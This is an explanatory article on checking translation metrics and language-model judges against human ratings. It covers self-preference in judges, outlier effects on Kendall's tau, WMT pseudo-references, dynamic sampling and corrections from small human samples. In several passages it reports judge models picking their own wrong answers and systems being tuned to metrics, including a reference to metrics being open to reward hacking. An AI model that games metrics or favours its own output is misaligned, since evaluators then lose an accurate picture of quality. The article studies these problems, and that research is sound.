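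In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to make judges less able to recognise their own writing. They had language models answer multiple-choice questions about long texts and explain their answers. Another model then replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. The table shows how often four of the judges chose correctly when their own answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

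| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The gains ranged from about 3 to 7 percentage points, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The synonyms probably didn't work by making the explanations worse, because human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered explanations, and judges reacted less to the same changes in other models' answers.

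Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition, but Mistral's results don't fit this explanation well. It identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time before the change and 7.1% after, yet its accuracy rose the most. Replacing words may also make a judge less likely to choose its own answer when that answer is right. Across both kinds of case, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, including by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

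A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style, the judges chose their own wrong answers more often. Without the style difference, their choices apparently depended more on which answer they agreed with.

Hiding which model wrote an answer can't correct a judge that rates a wrong answer as correct, a problem Roytburg and colleagues also raised. Letting the judge reason first doesn't reliably solve it either. Roytburg and colleagues found that on mathematics questions with step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B still voted for its own wrong answers 18.9 points more often than for another model's, while Llama 3.1 8B showed no such excess.

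### The automatic remedies compared

The results below come from different tasks and measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Test | Result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching sentence structure | Correlation with human corrections, one system | 0.54 in size, against 0.53 for TER | No test of fairness between kinds of system |
| Paraphrased references | WMT19, English to German | Better correlation with human ratings | Needs skilled writers, and can't help metrics without references |
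| Neural metrics in place of BLEU | Human ratings of output chosen with BLEURT | Credited an improvement that BLEU missed | Share errors with each other and with systems optimised against them |
| Held-out metric | Ranking Tower against strong rivals | 0.648 to 0.652 for three neural metrics, against 0.678 for COMET | Related metrics are inflated too |
| MintAdjust | The same ranking | 0.6846, against 0.6775 uncorrected | Keeps errors common to its input metrics |
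| Panel of different judges | Verga and colleagues: agreement with people on three sets of questions | Better than GPT-4, but little better than the best member | Kohli: nine judges worth about two, with 9.1% of unanimous MNLI answers wrong |
| Replacing redundant judges | Li and colleagues: panels of five or seven | 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate | Needs human labels to choose the members |
| Separate verdicts on five qualities | Four judges with high self-preference | Bias down 31.5% on average | Language models decided which answers were equal |
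| Replacing two words with synonyms | Mahbub and Feng: cases where the judge's own answer was wrong | 3 to 7 points more accurate for four judges | Fuller paraphrasing increased self-preference |

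## Human judgments as the check on metrics

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same translations. They may correlate the average scores of whole systems, or take the systems two at a time and count how often the metric and the raters prefer the same one. Kendall's τ turns that count into a number between −1 and 1:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

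The result depends heavily on which systems are in the test. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that a single very poor system can make a metric look far more accurate than it is. In this invented example, F is the poor system.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 84 | 83 | 82 | 81 | 80 | 40 |
| Metric score | 60 | 62 | 61 | 64 | 63 | 30 |

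Among A to E the correlation is −0.80, so the metric ranks the good systems almost backwards. With F included, the correlation is 0.98, because the gap between F and the rest outweighs all the metric's mistakes in ranking the others. An outlier can also lower the correlation, as Linear B's entry did for BLEU in 2005.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn remove outliers before computing the correlation. They measure each system's distance from the median human score, in units of 1.483 times the median of those distances, and drop any system more than 2.5 units away. In the example, the median score is 81.5 and the unit is about 2.2 points. Only F is dropped, at almost 19 units away. A, the next farthest, is just over one unit away. Since the rule uses only human scores, it won't remove a system merely because the metric misjudges it.

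Metrics look much weaker when the test concentrates on good translations. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) ran three metrics from the WMT25 automatic ranking, without reference translations, on 25,824 human-rated translations from 37 systems and seven language pairs.

| Metric | τ with the human ranking of systems | Pairs of translations in the same order as human ratings | Correlation among the best translations |
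|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 0.29 | 58.3% | 0.50 |
| CometKiwi | 0.17 | 56.6% | 0.07 |
| XCOMET | 0.12 | 55.9% | 0.17 |

Guessing would get half of the pairs right. The last column covers only the translation that people rated highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs, and this narrow range of quality lowers any metric's correlation.

MetricX's 0.50 is probably too high, because the calculation seems to pool the language pairs. People gave the best Czech-to-German translations an average of 98.7 points, and MetricX gave them an average penalty of 3.98. For the best Icelandic translations, the averages were 83.4 and 7.57. Such differences between languages can produce a correlation even if the metric can't distinguish a good translation from a better one within a language.

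### A high correlation with one favoured system

A good result over many systems can hide a bias towards one of them. Many language pairs at WMT26 had no human reference translation, so Kanojia and colleagues built "pseudo-references", machine translations that stand in for human ones. Seven models produced up to 26 candidates per document, and a procedure based on MetricX picked one.

The team then used chrF to rank the contest's systems by how closely their output matched the machine-made pseudo-references. For 30 systems on texts that also had a human translation, the ranking's correlation with human ratings (τ) was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translation, so the pseudo-references worked as well as human ones by this measure.

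GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score of any system, but human raters placed it eighth. It had also written 23% of the pseudo-references. Such an error barely changes Kendall's τ. Moving one system from eighth place to first reverses its order with only seven others, and 38 systems make 703 pairs, so τ falls by 14/703, or 0.02. To find out whether a metric favours a family of systems, one has to compare that family's metric scores with its human scores directly, as von Däniken and colleagues did for XCOMET.

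### How the mix of systems rewards one kind of metric

The systems in a test also determine which aspect of quality matters most in it. Suppose a human score is the sum of an adequacy score and a fluency score, and that the two vary independently across systems. A metric that measured adequacy perfectly and ignored fluency would have this correlation with the human score:

r = σ_a / √(σ_a² + σ_f²)

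Here σ_a and σ_f are the standard deviations of adequacy and fluency across the systems. If they are 4 and 2 points, the adequacy metric has a correlation of 0.89, and an equally perfect fluency metric has a correlation of 0.45. If the systems differed more in fluency than in adequacy, the fluency metric would have the higher correlation, even though neither metric had changed.

In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh and colleagues (2025) found that most popular metrics follow adequacy more closely than fluency, and that WMT's standard test of metrics favours those that do, partly because of the mix of systems in its data. To control for that mix, they added synthetic translation systems to the test. A synthetic system needs no new translations, because each sentence can come from whichever real system has the required level of adequacy or fluency.

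This can balance a test, but it doesn't determine the right balance. A reader of a medical leaflet needs adequacy much more than a reader of an advertisement does. A follow-up by Shayegh and Kazemi, listed in Machine Translate's WMT26 programme, makes the balance an adjustable parameter.

### Counting a person's corrections

People can check a metric by correcting translations as well as by rating them. HTER, which favoured the rule-based system in the Basque study, counts the edits a person makes when correcting a translation with as few changes as possible. The earlier sentence about a committee and its budget shows why HTER's results can differ from BLEU's.

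| Output | BLEU | Corrections needed | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee approved the household on Monday. | 0.50 | 1 in 8 tokens | 12.5% |
| The budget was approved by the committee on Monday. | 0 | none | 0% |

BLEU compares both outputs with a fixed reference in the active voice, while the HTER editor has no reason to change the passive sentence. Snover and colleagues introduced HTER in 2006 and found that it correlated more closely with human judgments than BLEU did.

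HTER takes a lot of human labour. At five minutes per sentence, correcting 500 sentences takes about 42 hours for one system and more than 800 hours for twenty. The corrections also can't be reused fairly for a new version of the system, because they were tailored to the old output. HTER gives every edit the same weight, so correcting a wrong year counts no more than correcting a clumsy adjective.

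When a lightly edited machine output becomes the reference for other systems, it keeps most of the first system's wording, so a metric that compares outputs with it will favour that system and others that write like it. In the companion contest for metrics, WMT (2026) warned entrants that any references would be machine output that people had edited, or that software had selected and reviewed. It ranked the metrics by their correlation with human scores.

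### What the translation contest changed in 2026

In 2025 the automatic ranking decided which systems people would rate. In March 2026 the lead organiser, Kocmi (2026), announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every system, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". WMT's published rules still allowed the organisers to leave out broken systems and, if there were too many entries, the worst of those outside the constrained category. The organisers also dropped the preliminary automatic ranking and switched to side-by-side ratings.

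The rules list these changes without mentioning metric bias, although *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* had warned about it. The organisers' research on the new methods mostly discusses cost and noise. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) argue that rating weak systems as often as strong ones wastes money. They also note that metrics are open to reward hacking and less accurate for the best systems, so the organisers were aware of the problem even if it wasn't their stated reason for the changes.

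Their method, dynamic sampling, made it affordable to include every system. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. People rate every system on the same few texts (five in the team's simulations).
2. Software ranks the systems by their average human score so far.
3. It draws the next system to rate at random, with a probability proportional to 1/rank.
4. It updates the ranking with each new rating and repeats the draw until the budget runs out.

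With 20 systems, the current leader gets about 28% of the draws, the tenth-ranked system 3% and the last 1.4%. An equal split would give each 5%. Some systems may by chance receive more of the difficult texts, so the software can also estimate each text's difficulty and adjust for it.

Zouhar and colleagues simulated the method on 37 earlier WMT campaigns. They measured agreement with the full human ranking using a version of τ that gives most weight to the top places. Agreement averaged 0.951 with dynamic sampling and 0.924 when all systems were treated equally. Dynamic sampling is less precise about the lower ranks.

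Dynamic sampling also removes one way for a metric's bias to affect the result, because a system's first human ratings now determine how many more it gets. A system whose first ratings are poor still has some chance of getting more.

### What the 2026 ratings revealed about the metrics

The released ratings cover 48 systems and more than 100,000 items. Kanojia and colleagues analysed them for 16 language pairs. On average, people rated human translations written from scratch above the output of every machine system.

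They had entered their pseudo-references as a contestant, so the ratings also tested how well MetricX had chosen, and it had chosen badly. The selected translations that came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 81.4 points, at most 2.1 points behind any of the six strongest contestants on the same texts. Those that came from the five open models averaged 65.2, between 14.4 and 17.3 points behind all six. Gemini's own entry scored about 82.5 on both groups of texts, so the second group wasn't harder.

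| Candidate written by | Average MetricX penalty, all candidates | Human score where selected |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower-Plus | 9.51 | 63.9 |
| Aya Expanse | 12.53 | 67.1 |
| EuroLLM | 13.03 | 62.6 |

MetricX scored TranslateGemma best of the seven models, but people gave its selected translations one of the lowest average scores. A shared bias is plausible because Google built both MetricX and TranslateGemma, and Kanojia and colleagues had warned that candidate systems might have been tuned on the same families of metrics used to choose among them.

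There is another explanation, though. TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 ran with their own built-in prompts, while the other models received the contest's instructions on matters such as style and format. Raters counted failures to follow these instructions as errors and judged spoken material against the original video, whereas MetricX scored only the text. The gap was widest on spoken material, where the open models' selected translations were about 24 points behind the strongest contestants. Rerunning TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 with the full instructions would help separate the two explanations.

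The episode also shows the risk of validating a metric on old data. Kanojia and colleagues chose MetricX because it had agreed best with the 2025 ratings. Among their selected text-only documents in 2026, its correlation with human scores was 0.07.

Some of the metrics' failures were easier to catch. An earlier version of the selector, guided by MetricX and CometKiwi, picked about 145 documents in the wrong language, often fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh or Belarusian. Language identification software found them without human ratings.

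Another automatic evaluator, *FACET*, misjudged the human translators in the 2026 metrics contest. It gave edited machine translations an average rank of 1.3 and human translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3 (*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, 2026). Its developers couldn't tell whether it was rewarding polish or something else, and left the question to the human evaluation.

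The ratings suggest that people saw no such gap. They scored human translations written from scratch 5.7 points above the pseudo-references and edited ones 5.8 points above, in each case on the texts the two sets shared. FACET therefore probably underrated the translations written from scratch. A bias toward text that began as machine output would explain this, but the two comparisons cover different texts and languages, and nobody has tested that cause directly.

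### Correcting many automatic scores with a few human ratings

A small set of human ratings can correct a metric's scores on a much larger test. One family of such methods is called prediction-powered inference. In a hypothetical example, a metric scores two systems, A and B, on 1,000 passages, and people rate a random 100 of them. System A's developers have optimised it against the metric.

| | System A | System B |
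|---|---|---|
| Metric average, all 1,000 passages | 86 | 84 |
| Metric average, the 100 rated passages | 87 | 83 |
| Human average, the same 100 passages | 81 | 81 |
| Correction (human minus metric) | −6 | −2 |
| Corrected average | 80 | 82 |

The metric put A ahead, the human ratings alone produced a tie, and the corrected scores put B ahead. The correction removes the 6 points by which the metric overrated A and adjusts for the rated passages being slightly easier than usual for A and slightly harder for B.

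Each system needs its own correction. If the evaluators had pooled the ratings and subtracted the average error of 4 points from both scores, A would still have led, by 82 to 80. A correction learned from older systems can fail on a new system tuned to the metric, because it can't include that system's extra bias.

The correction is also uncertain. If the differences between human and metric scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, each correction has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1 point, and the gap between the systems has a standard error of about 1.4. The 95% interval for B's lead then runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, so B might not be better. With 400 rated passages, it would run from 0.6 to 3.4.

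How much human work the metric saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human ratings of a system's individual passages. If the metric scores are plentiful and the method gives them the best possible weight, n ratings are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

ratings without the metric. On the WMT25 data, Kanojia and colleagues found correlations between 0.17 and 0.55 for individual translations, depending on the metric and language pair. At those values, 100 human ratings would be worth between 103 and 143. That is only a rough guide, because the correlations mix many systems, but it suggests that a translation metric often saves little.

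Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The result applies to answers that are either right or wrong.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The judge is most useful if it catches all ten wrong answers and its ten errors are all rejections of correct answers. Even then, half of its rejections are mistakes. In this case, ρ² is 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 180 human labels alone. If the model and judge improve but remain equally accurate, the 180 figure rises toward 200 but never passes it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt found even smaller savings in their experiments.

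A judge that is clearly better than the model can save more human labels, but developers most need evaluations of their newest models, for which a better judge may not exist. The limit is on how many labels a judge can save. Correcting the judge's scores with a random sample of human labels still removes its bias relative to those labels, including self-preference. Translation ratings are graded, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly, though the formula for n does.

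### When human ratings disagree

All of these checks treat human ratings as the truth, but the ratings have their own problems. In the contrastive rating study by Zouhar and colleagues, when annotators rated three translations at a time and unknowingly scored one of them again later, their two scores differed by an average of 10.5 points out of 100. A translation's score also fell by about half a point on average when a stronger translation was shown beside it, which is one reason to choose at random which translations appear together.

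In a smaller test with one translation shown at a time, clearer guidelines and a scale with described steps reduced the average disagreement between two annotators from 15.9 points to 13.4.

Random disagreement averages out over enough ratings, but the choice of method can change the ranking. WMT25's raters scored the human English-to-Japanese translation above Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators rate a sample of the same material, three translations at a time, Gemini scored 83.2 and the human translation 81.3. When translations were shown one at a time, the human translation came fifth of ten. The sample had only 97 passages, and the raters and instructions differed from WMT25's, so it's unclear which result is closer to the truth.

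*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found similar conflicts in ratings of eight systems. WMT's ratings separated the systems into only two groups, one of which contained seven of them. New ratings with the same general method separated them into six groups, and a more detailed method separated them into seven. The rankings also depended on which aspect of quality the method emphasised. For example, machine systems now beat the human reference on accuracy, but not necessarily on other aspects.

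Even the way scores are averaged can change the ranking. In the WMT26 data, a spoken document counts as one item, while a software document can contain dozens. Averaging over items puts the edited human translations eighth, while averaging within each document first puts them second. The same change drops the pseudo-references from 13th to 20th, because they did worst on spoken material. Neither calculation is wrong, but a metric could look better or worse depending on which one its evaluators choose.

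Biases that raters share with the metric are the hardest to detect. A hurried reader, like a neural metric, can give too high a score to a fluent translation with a small invented detail. Marking errors against the source makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out. If the raters in the worked example had given system A three points too many for its smooth style, its corrected score of 80 would also be three points too high. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would make that score more precise but wouldn't remove the error.
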